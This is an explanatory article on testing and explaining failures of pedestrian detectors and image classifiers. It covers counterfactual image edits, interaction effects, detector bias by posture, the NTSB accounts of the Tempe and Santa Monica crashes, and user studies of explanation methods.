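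A test that starts only from known misses also needs the repainting control, because some missed pedestrians score just below the threshold and almost any change to the image will lift a few of them over it. If the detector finds 15 of 100 missed pedestrians after the engineer repaints their coats the same dark colour, and 40 after the engineer makes the coats pale, the pale colour accounts for only about 25. The engineer should also put pale coats on people the detector already finds, since testing only misses can't show how many people the change would cause it to miss.

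### Do effects in rendered scenes hold in photographs?

Leclerc and colleagues tested this directly with objects in a studio, using 3D models of the room and of each object. For every object, they chose five rendered scenes that the classifier got right and five that it got wrong, rebuilt the scenes by hand, and photographed them from matching positions. In 85% of cases, the classifier was right on both the rendering and the photograph or wrong on both. Because half of the chosen renderings were failures, agreement by chance would have been about 50%. Agreement was lower for metal objects such as a hammer and a drill than for bowls and mugs, perhaps because metal surfaces are hard to render.

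The 85% applies to single scenes, and an effect measured across many scenes can shrink by more than 15%. If the photograph gave the opposite outcome in a random 15% of the coat scenes, the miss rates of 27% and 17% would become about 34% and 27%, and the effect would fall from 10 points to 7. Disagreements that depend on the coat would be worse. For example, if the renderer draws dark cloth too flat, the effect might not appear in photographs at all.

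Feifel trained a pedestrian detector on labelled synthetic images and unlabelled real ones, and reports that it adapted successfully to the real world (*Inherent Interpretability for Safe Pedestrian Detection with Deep Neural Networks*, dissertation defended in December 2025). So a detector can learn something about real people from synthetic ones, but this does not establish that a dark coat or a hidden shin has the same effect in both kinds of image. An engineer could check this by restaging a few dozen of the rendered pairs with volunteers, photographing them, and comparing the effect in the photographs with the effect in the renderings.

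### Two factors that matter only together

Changing one factor at a time can hide a cause even across thousands of scenes. The following invented miss rates come from two detectors, each tested on all four combinations of coat and shins:

| Condition | Detector C | Detector D |
|---|---|---|
| Pale coat, shins visible | 6% | 6% |
| Dark coat, shins visible | 7% | 30% |
| Pale coat, shins hidden | 8% | 31% |
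| Dark coat, shins hidden | 31% | 32% |

Detector C has trouble only when both conditions are present, so adding either one to easy scenes raises the miss rate by only 1 or 2 points, and each condition looks harmless. With detector D, as with the earlier detector B, either condition alone causes trouble, so removing just one from a hard scene lowers the miss rate by only 1 or 2 points.

The interaction measures how far the joint effect differs from the sum of the separate ones:

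interaction = (both conditions) − (dark coat only) − (hidden shins only) + (neither)

The sum is 31 − 7 − 8 + 6 = 22 points for detector C and 32 − 30 − 31 + 6 = −23 points for detector D. A large positive value suggests that the two conditions cause misses mainly in combination, and a large negative one suggests that either condition is enough by itself. With matched scenes, the engineer calculates this sum for every scene and averages the results. The standard error of that average is twice that of the coat's average effect in the same test, so equal precision takes four times as many scenes.

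Whether two factors interact also depends on whether their effects are measured as differences or ratios. Suppose a dark coat raises the miss rate from 5% to 10% when the pedestrian's shins are visible and from 15% to 30% when they are hidden. The coat adds 5 percentage points in the first case and 15 in the second, which is an interaction of 10 points. But it doubles the miss rate in both cases, so there is no interaction on a ratio scale.

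3DB can vary several factors at once to find failures that depend on a combination of them. The classifier usually recognised a rendered orange at twice its normal size, but it failed at that size in one brightly lit mountain scene. Averaging the results over sizes or over backgrounds would not have revealed this failure. Testing every combination of the seven suspected causes of the dusk pedestrian miss in 200 streets would take 25,600 pictures, a reasonable number to produce with a renderer.

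### Necessary and sufficient causes of simulated crashes

For a single failure, a program can search for the combination directly. Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues (2026), in *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems*, do this for simulated cars that crash into obstacles. Their two kinds of explanation answer different needs:

- A **sufficient explanation** is a minimal set of obstacles that reproduces the crash on an otherwise empty track. It helps engineers make the failure happen again.
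- A **necessary explanation** is a minimal set of obstacles whose removal from the full scene prevents that crash. It helps them avoid the failure.

Obstacles 3, 5 and 6 were sufficient to cause one crash, but removing obstacle 3 did not prevent it, because obstacles 1, 5 and 6 were also sufficient. Removing obstacles 1 and 3 together did prevent it, although those two could not have caused it on their own.

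The same definitions distinguish the detectors in the coat example. Take a scene in which a detector like C misses someone only because a dark coat and hidden shins occur together. The pair is one sufficient explanation, and each condition is a necessary one, since changing either gets the person detected. For a detector like D it is the other way round. Each condition is a sufficient explanation of the miss, and only the pair is necessary. (Amgoud and Cooper's sufficient reasons are different, because they name changes that are enough to end the miss.)

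Checking every set of obstacles takes too long when a scene has many, so Yaacov and colleagues test 50 random sets and note which ones change the outcome when removed. Each obstacle gets a degree of responsibility of 1 ÷ (size of the smallest outcome-changing set that contains it), so an obstacle that matters only as part of a pair gets ½. The program then removes obstacles in order of responsibility until the outcome changes, and puts back any that didn't need to be removed.

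They tested this on 1,500 crashes in two driving simulators, with 15 to 19 obstacles per scene. The obstacle that the car hit had to stay, because removing it would trivially prevent the crash. In every setting, the program needed fewer simulation runs on average than an exhaustive search, but the reduction varied widely. With 19 obstacles, it needed 176 runs instead of 383 on one type of track and 324 instead of 340 on another.

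In a second experiment, the program had to find a complete counterfactual, a similar scene without the crash. It used a third of its 400 runs to find necessary explanations and the rest to move only the obstacles in those explanations. Yaacov and colleagues compared it with random changes and with DeCaF, an earlier method that learns from previous passes and failures to guide its search for a nearby pass. In the simpler simulator, both their program and random changes always succeeded, while DeCaF sometimes failed. In the harder one, their program succeeded most often. Their program also found the closest scenes in nearly every setting, and DeCaF was slower throughout.

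Random search did well at finding a scene that changed the outcome, so the main benefit of the causal search was finding scenes closer to the original. The outcome counts as changed even if the car avoids the original obstacle but hits another, so an equivalent search on a detector would need a foil that specifies the correct detection.

### From many images to a sentence

Tests like these need a factor to vary, and someone has to think of it. Zablocki, Gerard and colleagues (2024), in *GIFT*, get their ideas from counterfactual images. (The work comes from the laboratory behind STEEX and OCTET, and Zablocki and colleagues published a revised version in 2026.) The procedure has five stages:

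1. A method such as OCTET makes counterfactual images for many query images.
2. A model that compares pictures describes each change in words, such as "the red thing became purple".
3. A language model reads all the descriptions, together with the classifier's outputs, and proposes general rules.
4. The program checks each rule, first by correlation and then by editing other images.
5. It combines the rules and checks the combinations.

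The correlation check uses a model that answers questions about images to find out whether a concept *c*, such as a red object, is present. It then calculates I(c; y) ÷ H(c), which is the share of the uncertainty about the concept that disappears once the classifier's output *y* is known. The more expensive check adds the concept to images that lack it and removes it from images that have it. For each image, the individual effect is the output with the concept minus the output without it. The overall measure is

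causal concept effect = |sum of the individual effects| ÷ number of images

With outputs of 0 and 1, this is the matched-pair estimate without its sign, so the coat example would score 0.10.

The check matters because the language model in the third stage has no access to the classifier and can produce a rule that the classifier doesn't follow. In the paper's main illustration, the classifier recognises images that contain a red metal object. That combined rule had an effect of 62%, compared with 12% to 43% for the other candidates.

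But a low score doesn't disprove a rule. The procedure found the right rule for classifiers trained to recognise a purple object or a metal object, yet the measured effect was 71% for purple and 24% for metal. Many of the edits probably failed, because perfect edits should have given almost 100% if the classifiers had learned their rules well.

Effects in opposite directions also cancel out. The detector described earlier misses dark clothes on a dark road and pale clothes on snow. If half of the streets are snowy, and dark and pale coats are equally common on both kinds of street, the correlation and the causal concept effect are both zero. Yet changing the coat reverses the outcome on every street. Only a rule about clothes that match the background would pass the checks.

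For a driving classifier, the procedure suggested that a car in the left lane can lead to the output "cannot turn right". This dependence is unexpected and worth testing in more scenes. Using the procedure for missed pedestrians would first require a reliable way to make counterfactual images of the misses.

*VISLIX* (Yan, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) instead starts from a detector's recorded errors and doesn't edit any images. The program cuts out each error with some of its surroundings and groups similar cases. A model that can process images generates answers to questions about each case, such as its weather and lighting. A language model generates up to ten rounds of further questions, then a proposed cause, and finally a summary of the causes for the whole group.

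One detector they examined detected people in everyday photographs. It missed 808 of about 4,000 people, or 20%. The program sorted its misses and false detections into 24 groups. Experts who explored these groups found some involving horses, boats, infants and people inside vehicles, often with part of the person hidden.

Some of the proposed causes were wrong, although the published examples concern false detections rather than misses. The program reported that a dog detector had mistaken towels and pillows for parts of a dog, but more likely the towels and pillows had hidden part of the dog. It also failed to identify the small size of some chairs as a possible cause. Yan and colleagues tried telling the language model how much of the picture each detection covered, but this often made no difference. Failing to identify size as a cause would be a serious problem for distant pedestrians,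 who appear small in the picture.

An expert using the tool suspected that snow harmed a car detector. A text search for snowy scenes returned five false detections and eight misses, with a recall of 0.27, which implies only three correct detections. The low recall is weak evidence that snow harms the detector, because the search started from errors and the program added correct detections only if they resembled those errors closely enough. A proper test would add snow to photographs of cars that the detector finds and remove it from photographs of cars that it misses.

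Yan and colleagues also retrained the person detector on images resembling eight problem groups, which raised its mean average precision (an overall accuracy score) from 0.754 to about 0.79. This shows that the groups were useful. It doesn't show that the explanations were right, because choosing the training images by visual similarity, without the explanations, worked about as well overall as choosing them by the written descriptions.

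### What a safety argument needs

A safety argument is a structured case, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. KI Absicherung, a federally funded German consortium project, has been trying to build one for pedestrian detection. Feifel describes two standards that apply. ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, such as software bugs and broken sensors. ISO 21448 covers systems that work as built but aren't good enough, so a triggering event exposes a weakness in the network and leads to a failure. The missed pedestrian at dusk falls under ISO 21448.

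In one of Feifel's examples, adding black and white specks to a street photograph makes a detector miss the pedestrian directly in front of the car. To judge the risk, engineers need to know how often such noise causes a miss and how often cameras produce it. A test over many scenes can estimate the first.

Gauerhof and colleagues derive requirements for a pedestrian detector and its data from a vehicle's safety goal. The car must stop if someone is using a crossing, so the detector must find people on or near the crossing from 50 metres away, and it may miss a person in at most one frame out of five. The data must include enough variety in lighting, weather, pose, distance and occlusion. The public video collection they examined failed several of these requirements because it had no fog, sunset light or running pedestrians, and most of the people in it were much closer than 50 metres. They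 suggest filling some gaps by adding synthetic weather or masking parts of pedestrians, but warn that generated images must closely resemble real ones.

Matched tests can measure how much each condition in such a list affects detection, but the measurement has to fit the requirement. In the invented coat example, the miss rate is 17% for pale coats, below the one-in-five limit, and 27% for dark ones, above it. The 17% rate doesn't show that the detector passes for pale coats, because it could mean that the detector misses each person in 17% of frames, which meets the requirement, or that it misses 17% of people in every frame, which is dangerous. Single pictures can't distinguish these cases, so the engineer has to render short sequences and count the misses for each person.

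The manufacturer can also use the results to limit where and when the car may drive itself. Gauerhof and colleagues assume a car that drives itself only in daylight on British roads. If tests over many streets show that misses rise steeply as the light fades, the manufacturer can improve the detector or switch off automated driving earlier in the evening. Switching it off earlier requires knowing the miss rate at each level of light, but not why the detector has trouble in the dark.

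## Records of missed pedestrians and of crashes

Records of past misses can show which conditions often accompany misses in ordinary photographs, and those conditions are worth varying in rendered or edited street scenes. Khoshkdahan and colleagues studied eight detectors, including ALFNet and Cascade R-CNN, to see whether misses were associated with a person's posture or with which parts of the body were hidden from the camera.

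### Sorting pedestrians by posture

Their 194,909 pedestrians appear in 34,720 images from 31 European cities. For each person, the dataset gives the positions of 17 points on the body, including hidden ones, and the direction the person faces. A program used this information to sort people into groups:

- **Legs:** The legs count as together if neither knee bends by more than 12° and the two lines from hip to ankle are nearly parallel (within 10°) or don't cross above the ankles. Otherwise they count as apart.
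- **Elbows:** The arms count as bent if at least one elbow bends by 90° or more.
- **View:** A front view is within 60° of facing the car, and a back view is within 60° of facing directly away. Everything in between is a side view.
- **Hidden joints:** For each of the 17 points, the program compares people whose point is visible with people whose point is hidden by an object, another pedestrian or their own body.

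Five of the detectors were designed to detect pedestrians and trained on CityPersons. Two were general-purpose YOLOv12 models, one small (S) and one large (X). The last was the small model after further training on CityPersons.

With so many pedestrians, even a trivial difference between two groups passes a test of statistical significance. Khoshkdahan and colleagues therefore also report an effect size, Cohen's h, for two miss rates p₁ and p₂:

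h = 2 × (arcsin √p₁ − arcsin √p₂)

The same gap between two miss rates gives a larger h when both rates are low. Miss rates of 10% and 5% give an h of 0.19, while 50% and 45% give 0.10.

### Which pedestrians the detectors missed more often

At a threshold of 0.25, the detectors missed 22.47% of people on average. The published gaps and group sizes imply these average miss rates:

| Group | Share of pedestrians | Miss rate |
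|---|---|---|
| Legs together | 38.9% | 26.6% |
| Legs apart | 61.1% | 19.8% |
| Side view | 31.3% | 25.5% |
| Front view | 38.6% | 22.5% |
| Back view | 30.1% | 19.2% |
| Straight elbows | 74.7% | 23.7% |
| Bent elbow | 25.3% | 18.8% |

Hidden joints made a bigger difference. The miss rate was on average 21.1 percentage points higher when a lower-body joint was hidden, 12.2 points higher for an upper-body joint and 4.7 points higher for a joint in the head. Within the lower body, the gap was about 23 points for ankles and knees and 18 for hips. A typical case of a hidden lower body is someone behind a car, like the dusk pedestrian.

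The effects differed greatly between detectors. At a threshold of 0.50, having the legs together raised the miss rate by 14.8 points for YOLOv12-X but only 2.1 for Cascade R-CNN. A hidden left ankle raised it by 39.0 and 8.8 points respectively. Cascade R-CNN has the smallest bias in percentage points, as Khoshkdahan and colleagues conclude, but it missed only 8.14% of people overall, so a gap of 8.8 points is still large for it. At the same threshold, YOLOv12-X missed people seen from the side and from the front about equally often. An engineer who suspects the side view should therefore check the figures for the detector that missed the pedestrian rather than the average.

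Further training on CityPersons reduced the small YOLO model's left-ankle gap from 32.7 to 20.9 points at a threshold of 0.25, but the gap between side and back views grew from 3.7 to 7.9 points.

Distance might explain the posture gaps if, for example, people with their legs together tend to stand farther away. To check this, Khoshkdahan and colleagues repeated the analysis on the half of the pedestrians who were more than 110 pixels tall. The gap for legs together changed by only 0.11 points, and the gap between side and front views grew from 3.0 to 4.2. Distance therefore probably explains little of the effect of posture. But the check is coarse, because it groups people 120 pixels tall with people 400 pixels tall.

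### Age, skin tone and darkness

Khoshkdahan and colleagues, summarising earlier findings about age, sex and skin tone, also report that Brandao (2019) found detectors missed children about 1.3 to 1.4 times as often as adults. If that ratio applied to a miss rate of 22%, the gap would be 7 to 9 percentage points, as large as the gap for legs together. Part of the age gap may be due to height, since shorter pedestrians take up fewer pixels and a parked car hides more of them.

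In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) report a miss rate 1.19% higher for women than for men. They labelled fewer than 5,000 pedestrians per dataset by hand. With 2,500 women, 2,500 men and a miss rate near 20%, the difference would have a standard error of about 1.1 points, so a gap of this size in one dataset could easily be due to chance. They also found stronger biases at night, which is a reason to test suspected causes in the dusk scene itself.

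The evidence on skin tone is harder to interpret. Khoshkdahan and colleagues cite Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern (2019) for the claim that detectors miss people with darker skin more often, but the figure they give is 2.8% lower precision in low light. Precision is the share of a detector's boxes that are correct. False detections can lower it even when the detector misses nobody, so this figure doesn't show how much miss rates differ, if at all.

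### From a group to one miss

These gaps suggest that an engineer should first try editing the image to show the dusk pedestrian's shins, and then try separating the legs. They don't show that either condition caused the miss, partly because conditions often occur together. For example, a person in a crowd often has hidden legs, stands close to other people whose boxes may interfere, and may be far from the car.

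A hypothetical detector misses 30% of people in crowds and 10% of people elsewhere, whether or not their legs are visible. The test set has 1,000 people in crowds, 800 of them with hidden legs, and 1,000 people elsewhere, 200 of them with hidden legs. The detector misses 240 + 20 = 260 of the 1,000 people with hidden legs (26%) and 60 + 80 = 140 of the 1,000 with visible legs (14%), although uncovering the legs would not change the miss rate in either setting.

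The posture groups overlap in similar ways. In a side view, the body often hides the far arm. A hidden ankle usually comes with a hidden knee, so their 23-point gaps can't be added together. When a parked car hides someone's shins, the "legs together" label depends partly on where an annotator thought the ankles were. The ankles aren't visible to the detector either, so while the car hides the dusk pedestrian's shins, their stance can affect the score only through the thighs.

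Even if the gap in miss rates is entirely causal, it is weak evidence about why the classifier missed a particular person. Suppose the legs-together stance accounts for the whole difference between 26.6% and 19.8%, and separating the legs never causes a miss. Separating everyone's legs would then prevent 6.8 ÷ 26.6, or about a quarter, of the misses in this group. If the dusk pedestrian is a typical member, there is about a one in four chance that separating the legs would have prevented the miss.

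The same calculation gives more support to the hidden shins as the cause of the miss. If ankles are hidden about as often as the average joint (39.3% of the time), the miss rates are roughly 36% with a hidden ankle and 14% with a visible one. Uncovering the ankles, and whatever else is hidden with them, would then prevent about three in five of the misses with a hidden ankle. That is a good reason to make this variant first, but the detector still has to be run on it.

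### Tempe: a pedestrian detected but never recognised

A crash investigation looks at one event in much more detail. But a car can hit a pedestrian even when no image classifier missed them, as happened in a fatal collision in Tempe, Arizona.

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a lit road, away from any crosswalk. An automated system was driving, and the human operator was looking at her phone. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency that investigates accidents, reconstructed the events from the car's data. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this sequence:

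| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
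| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly ahead |

Radar first detected her when the car was nearly 110 metres away. The later classifications came from lidar, which measures distances with laser light. The system also had eleven cameras and combined all three kinds of sensor, but the NTSB's timeline doesn't list what the cameras alone detected, so it can't show whether an image classifier missed her.

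The changes of class mattered because the software predicted an object's movement from its previous positions and a "goal" typical of its class, such as following the lane for a vehicle. Whenever the class changed, the software discarded the previous positions. An object classed as "other" had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary. The woman was walking steadily across the road, but the software repeatedly lost the evidence that she was moving.

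The system never classed her as a pedestrian. It assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk either, but if it had kept her in that class, it could have predicted from her speed that she would cross. Keeping her in a wrong class might not have been enough, because when the system classed her as a vehicle or bicycle for two readings in a row, it predicted that she would travel along the left lane.

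The system could brake at up to 7 metres per second squared and could increase its braking by up to 5 metres per second squared each second. Stopping from 44.6 mph within these limits takes about 42 metres, which the car covered in 2.1 seconds. Ignoring processing delays, the car could have stopped before reaching her if the software had made a correct prediction more than 2.1 seconds before impact. It made one 1.2 seconds before impact. The software then held back its braking for one second to check the hazard and give the operator time to act, a measure meant to prevent violent reactions to false alarms. By the end of that second, it could no longer avoid the collision within its limits, so it only began to slow the car gradually.

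A changed photograph would explain this crash poorly, because painting the bicycle out of the camera images would leave it in the lidar data, which supplied most of the classifications. More useful comparisons would be the same recordings with the class held at "pedestrian", or with software that keeps previous positions when the class changes. Uber later made the second change.

The NTSB gave the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, with Uber's poor safety management among the contributing factors. It found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. These findings are compatible with the account of the software because they answer a different contrastive question, which is why nobody intervened when the system failed.

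### Santa Monica: a child who came out between two cars

An empty Waymo robotaxi hit a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account, describes a clear morning and a dry road. The girl got out of the last of five cars queuing at a stop sign and crossed quickly between that car and a large SUV in front of it. The robotaxi, coming the other way at 17 mph, braked but struck her near its right headlight, causing minor injuries.

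*Waymo Driverless Vehicle Hits Child in California* quotes Waymo's statement that its system detected the child "as soon as they began to emerge" from behind the stopped SUV. The NTSB confirmed the braking from video, but its account gives no time of detection, so Waymo's claim has no published independent confirmation. If the claim is true, the running example doesn't apply here, because the SUV hid the child until she emerged and the system then detected her.

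Waymo also says that the car slowed to under 6 mph before contact, and that its peer-reviewed model of a fully attentive human driver predicts an impact at about 14 mph (Los Angeles Times, *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school*, 2026). The comparison depends on a small difference in reaction time. If both drivers brake at 8 metres per second squared, the human hits at 14 mph instead of 6 by starting to brake about 2 metres, or roughly a quarter of a second, later.

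The comparison also uses the same approach speed for the human driver as for the car. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, is investigating that speed. Its investigation, opened on 28 January by the *ODI Resume* (2026), covers whether the car was cautious enough near a school at drop-off time. The document mentions speed limits and the car's behaviour after the impact, but not a failure to detect the child.

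A lower speed could have prevented the collision. Under constant braking, the square of a car's speed falls in proportion to the distance it travels. On Waymo's figures, the braking distance that slowed the car from 17 mph to 6 mph would have stopped a car travelling at √(17² − 6²) = 15.9 mph. A car travelling at 15 mph that braked equally hard from the same point would therefore have stopped just before reaching the girl. The limit at the crash site was 25 mph, but a 15 mph zone ended about 40 feet away. This calculation is rough because the figures are rounded, and it doesn't show that Waymo's car broke a rule. The explanation again depends on the foil. The system did well compared with a slower-reacting human at the same speed, but its speed explains the collision when the foil is the same system at 15 mph.

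Changed images could still be useful in this case. Replacing the SUV with a low car would show whether an earlier view of the child leads to earlier braking. Adding children to the pavement, or removing the ones who were there, would show whether their presence affects the speed the system chooses. The second test is closer to NHTSA's question, and its outcome is a planned speed instead of a bounding box.

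The two federal accounts differ on a detail that such variants would need to get right. The NTSB places the SUV in a queue at a stop sign, whereas NHTSA's opening notice describes it as double-parked. A system might reasonably treat a queue about to move differently from a row of cars dropping off children.

Neither agency has published a conclusion. The NTSB lists every aspect of the crash as still under investigation. Reuters mentioned NHTSA's investigation on 9 November 2026 but reported no outcome (*US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, The Straits Times).

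### What it takes to rerun a crash

To test variants of a real crash, an investigator needs much more than the photograph in the dusk example:

- **Recordings from every sensor:** These must include the time of each reading and the sensors' calibration. The Tempe car had one lidar unit, eight radars and eleven cameras, not counting its short-range parking sensors.
- **The exact software:** This includes the trained networks and all thresholds. The Tempe car ran version 2018.071.3pl. A label such as "5th generation", which both agencies use for the Waymo system, could cover many updates.
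- **The seconds before the failure:** A system that tracks objects may respond differently to the same picture depending on what it saw earlier.
- **The discarded results:** The investigator needs the low-scoring boxes and rejected classes to tell one kind of miss from another.

The investigator should first replay the unedited recordings and check that the software produces the same classes, paths and braking as it did on the road. This is the same kind of check as with the dusk photograph, where an unedited copy has to score near 0.31.

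Edits then have to agree across sensors and over time. Removing a parked SUV from a single camera frame leaves its lidar points in place and lets it reappear in the next frame. At ten frames per second, five seconds of video from three cameras would require 150 consistent edits. If a variant makes the system brake earlier than it did on the road, the remaining recordings show the street from places the car would no longer have reached. The replay can therefore show that the system would have braked, but finding out whether it would have stopped in time requires a simulation.

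Testing a newer version of the software can show whether it would detect the pedestrian, but not necessarily why the older version missed her. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber told the NTSB its revised system would have correctly identified the woman in Tempe and begun braking more than four seconds before the original impact. But Uber had changed how the system combined sensor data, predicted paths and responded to emergencies, so this result alone doesn't show which change mattered. A company's account of a fix also needs checking. NHTSA is investigating whether a Waymo update stopped its cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights, because most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo said that every affected car had the update.

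In the Tempe case, Uber gave the NTSB a large set of data and played back the sensor recordings when the agency asked. Investigators could therefore reconstruct what the system did, but they depended on the company's cooperation and tools.

Much less is public about Santa Monica. NHTSA asked Waymo for the software version, video from the 30 seconds before contact, and a synchronised display of the car's planned path and the paths it predicted for others. It also asked how the system detects and classifies children, and for the results of any tests or simulations. In the public copy of Waymo's reply, the spaces for the answers are blank. The video and display would show what the system did, but outsiders would also need the software and the raw sensor data to run their own variants.

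Companies sometimes ask a regulator to keep an entire reply secret. Tesla did so when NHTSA asked how its Cybercab robotaxi complies with safety standards, according to UA.News' *Tesla asked to classify its response to NHTSA on Cybercab safety*. The inquiry concerned certification, not a crash. NHTSA's chief counsel reviews requests for confidentiality, and the agency can require the company to release a public version.

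## Experiments on whether people learn from the variants

A variant can be realistic, close to the original and faithful to the detector, and still mislead the engineer. Few researchers check for this. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues, 2022) cites a survey in which fewer than a third of the papers on counterfactual methods included any test with users, and only about 7% compared rival methods.

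Some user studies only measure which pictures people prefer. *DiG-IN* (2023) had 30 volunteers compare counterfactual images from two methods side by side, and left out cases where either method had failed. The user study in *Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Compositional Generative Models* also reports preferences. People may prefer a picture that doesn't help them predict what the classifier will do, so a test of learning has to use images they haven't seen before.

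### A driving classifier with a planted flaw

Zemni and colleagues ran such a test for OCTET, their method for moving and restyling objects in street scenes. They deliberately trained a flawed classifier to predict whether a car can turn right. Cars on either side of the road could affect its prediction, although only obstacles on the right should matter.

The participants were 40 volunteers who were familiar with deep learning. They filled in an online form with two phases:

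1. **Observation:** Everyone saw 16 street photographs with the classifier's output for each. Half of the participants also saw an OCTET counterfactual image for every photograph.
2. **Questionnaire:** Everyone saw 12 new photographs, without outputs or counterfactual images, and guessed the classifier's output.

The 20 people who had seen counterfactual images guessed correctly 70% of the time, compared with 52.5% for the 20 in the control group, a difference of about two photographs out of 12. If the reported p-value of 0.0028 is two-sided, the true gain is plausibly between about 6 and 29 percentage points.

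The researchers chose the photographs so that the classifier was right on half of them, with "yes" and "no" equally common among its right and wrong answers. Someone who ignored the classifier and judged each turn correctly would therefore have scored 50%. The control group did barely better, so they had learned almost nothing about the classifier from 16 examples with its outputs.

Participants also described in their own words how the classifier behaved. Thirteen of the 20 who had seen counterfactual images (65%) used the word "left", which Zemni and colleagues counted as finding the flaw. Nobody in the control group used it. A few people in the control group noticed that the classifier refused turns when the right lane looked free, but people in that group blamed yellow lines, the lighting or a car close ahead. One person who had seen counterfactual images asked whether the training had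 included mirrored photographs with unchanged labels.

Counting a single word is a crude measure. One of the 13 wrote "left" only when explaining a guess about a particular photograph, and then described the problem as one of lane width and parked cars. Still, a gap of 13 to 0 is far too large to be explained by chance or loose scoring. The 65% is much less certain, because with 20 people the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 43% and 82%.

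The choice of flaw probably helped OCTET, which is good at moving cars around in an image. It has no direct control over a pedestrian's stance, so a similar study with a detector that misses people whose legs are together might turn out differently. The participants also learned a general rule from 16 explained decisions, while an engineer investigating one missed pedestrian has only one.

### Counterfactual images against ordinary examples

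The group that saw OCTET's images saw twice as many pictures as the control group, so some of the benefit could have come from the extra examples rather than from the images being counterfactual.

In *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) gave every group the same number of images. They asked people which attributes of the picture the model relied on, whereas earlier studies, including one by Mertes and colleagues in 2020, had asked people to predict a model's outputs. The pictures showed two abstract animals, Peeky and Stretchy, each built from eight blocks. One pair of legs points inwards on Peeky and outwards on Stretchy. In the training pictures, the animals' colour and the shape of their blocks also correlated with the type of animal, so the classifier learned to use them too.

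One group saw 50 ordinary pictures in a grid, sorted by the classifier's score. Another saw rows in which a single picture gradually changed as the score moved from one animal to the other. Participants then rated five attributes as relevant or irrelevant to the classifier, with these shares of correct answers:

| Attribute | Used by the classifier? | Sorted pictures | Counterfactual images |
|---|---|---|---|
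| Position of the legs | Yes | 85.9% | 100% |
| Colour of the animal | Yes | 59.2% | 82.3% |
| Shape of the blocks | Yes, less | 93.0% | 90.3% |
| Background | Not consistently | 95.8% | 79.0% |
| Posture | Not consistently | 70.4% | 71.0% |
| All five | | 80.8% | 84.5% |

The overall difference could easily be due to chance, but counterfactual images clearly helped people notice the colour, which was hard to spot among ordinary pictures because both animals came in all colours. A third group, which saw highlighted regions that stood for concepts, got only about 32% right, which is worse than guessing. People in that group complained that a highlighted animal could mean its colour, shape or rotation. The same ambiguity makes heat maps hard to use on the image of the pedestrian at dusk.

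The background in the counterfactual images changed by only about a tenth as much as the animal's colour, but 21 people noticed the change, and 12 of them concluded that the background mattered. They were partly right, because when the researchers changed only the background, the classifier's label flipped for 2.6% of pictures, compared with 3.9% for the shape of the blocks. But the background didn't push the score in a consistent direction, so knowing about it would not help anyone predict an output. If a variant of the dusk scene makes the coat paler and the wall behind it very slightly brighter, some engineers will probably attribute the miss to the wall.

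The comparison may also make the counterfactual images seem more helpful than they were. Sixt and colleagues removed participants whose written answers showed copying or a serious misunderstanding, which left 62 of 80 people in the counterfactual group and 71 of 80 in the group with sorted pictures. If the counterfactual images confused more people, the exclusions hid some of that confusion.

Many participants expected a rule to hold for every picture, so they dismissed colour after seeing both blue and red animals of each type. Most people who reasoned this way failed to find the colour bias. Engineers could likewise dismiss the pale coat, even though it made the detector miss ten people it had found in dark coats in the invented test of 200 streets.

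### Predicting when a model will be wrong

Alipour, Ray and colleagues (2021) used real photographs in *Improving Users' Mental Model with Attention-directed Counterfactual Edits*. Their model answers written questions about a picture, such as which sport people are playing. A generator removed a region covering 10% to 20% of the photograph and filled the gap, and crowdworkers saw whether the model's answer changed.

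In the first task, some participants saw two such edits and then predicted whether removing a third region from the same photograph would change the answer. They scored 67.0%, compared with 61.3% for people who had seen no edits. The scores weight both outcomes equally, so someone who always gave the same prediction would score 50%. This shows that seeing edits can help people predict the effects of further edits of the same kind.

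The second task is closer to what an engineer needs. Participants predicted whether the model would answer the same question correctly for a different, unedited photograph. The table shows how often they were right:

| Examples shown first | When the model was right | When the model was wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.4% | 45.6% | 58.0% |
| Random photographs and questions | 78.3% | 46.3% | 62.3% |
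| Edits chosen from where people look | 73.1% | 54.5% | 63.8% |
| Edits chosen from the model's own attention | 77.2% | 42.8% | 60.0% |
| Real photographs with a different answer | 85.9% | 43.8% | 64.9% |

Alipour and colleagues conclude that people learn more from counterfactual examples than from random ones, but the evidence for edited images is weak. The better of the two kinds of edit beat random examples by 1.5 points. The standard error would be about 0.9 points if all the answers were independent, but each person gave 20 answers, so it is probably larger. The other kind of edit did worse than random examples.

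The middle column matters more for studying misses. Edits in the places where people look raised the share of the model's errors that participants foresaw from 46% to 54%, while real photographs with a different answer didn't help with errors. Scepticism may account for part of this gain, since people who have watched a model give silly answers to edited pictures will predict more failures everywhere. This group was also worse than the random-example group at predicting the model's successes, but that loss was smaller than the gain on errors.

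Edits chosen from the model's own attention did poorly, which is a mild reason for caution about methods that use the tested model to choose where to edit. But attention weights are only one guide to what a model uses, and a mask based on a detector's gradient might work better.

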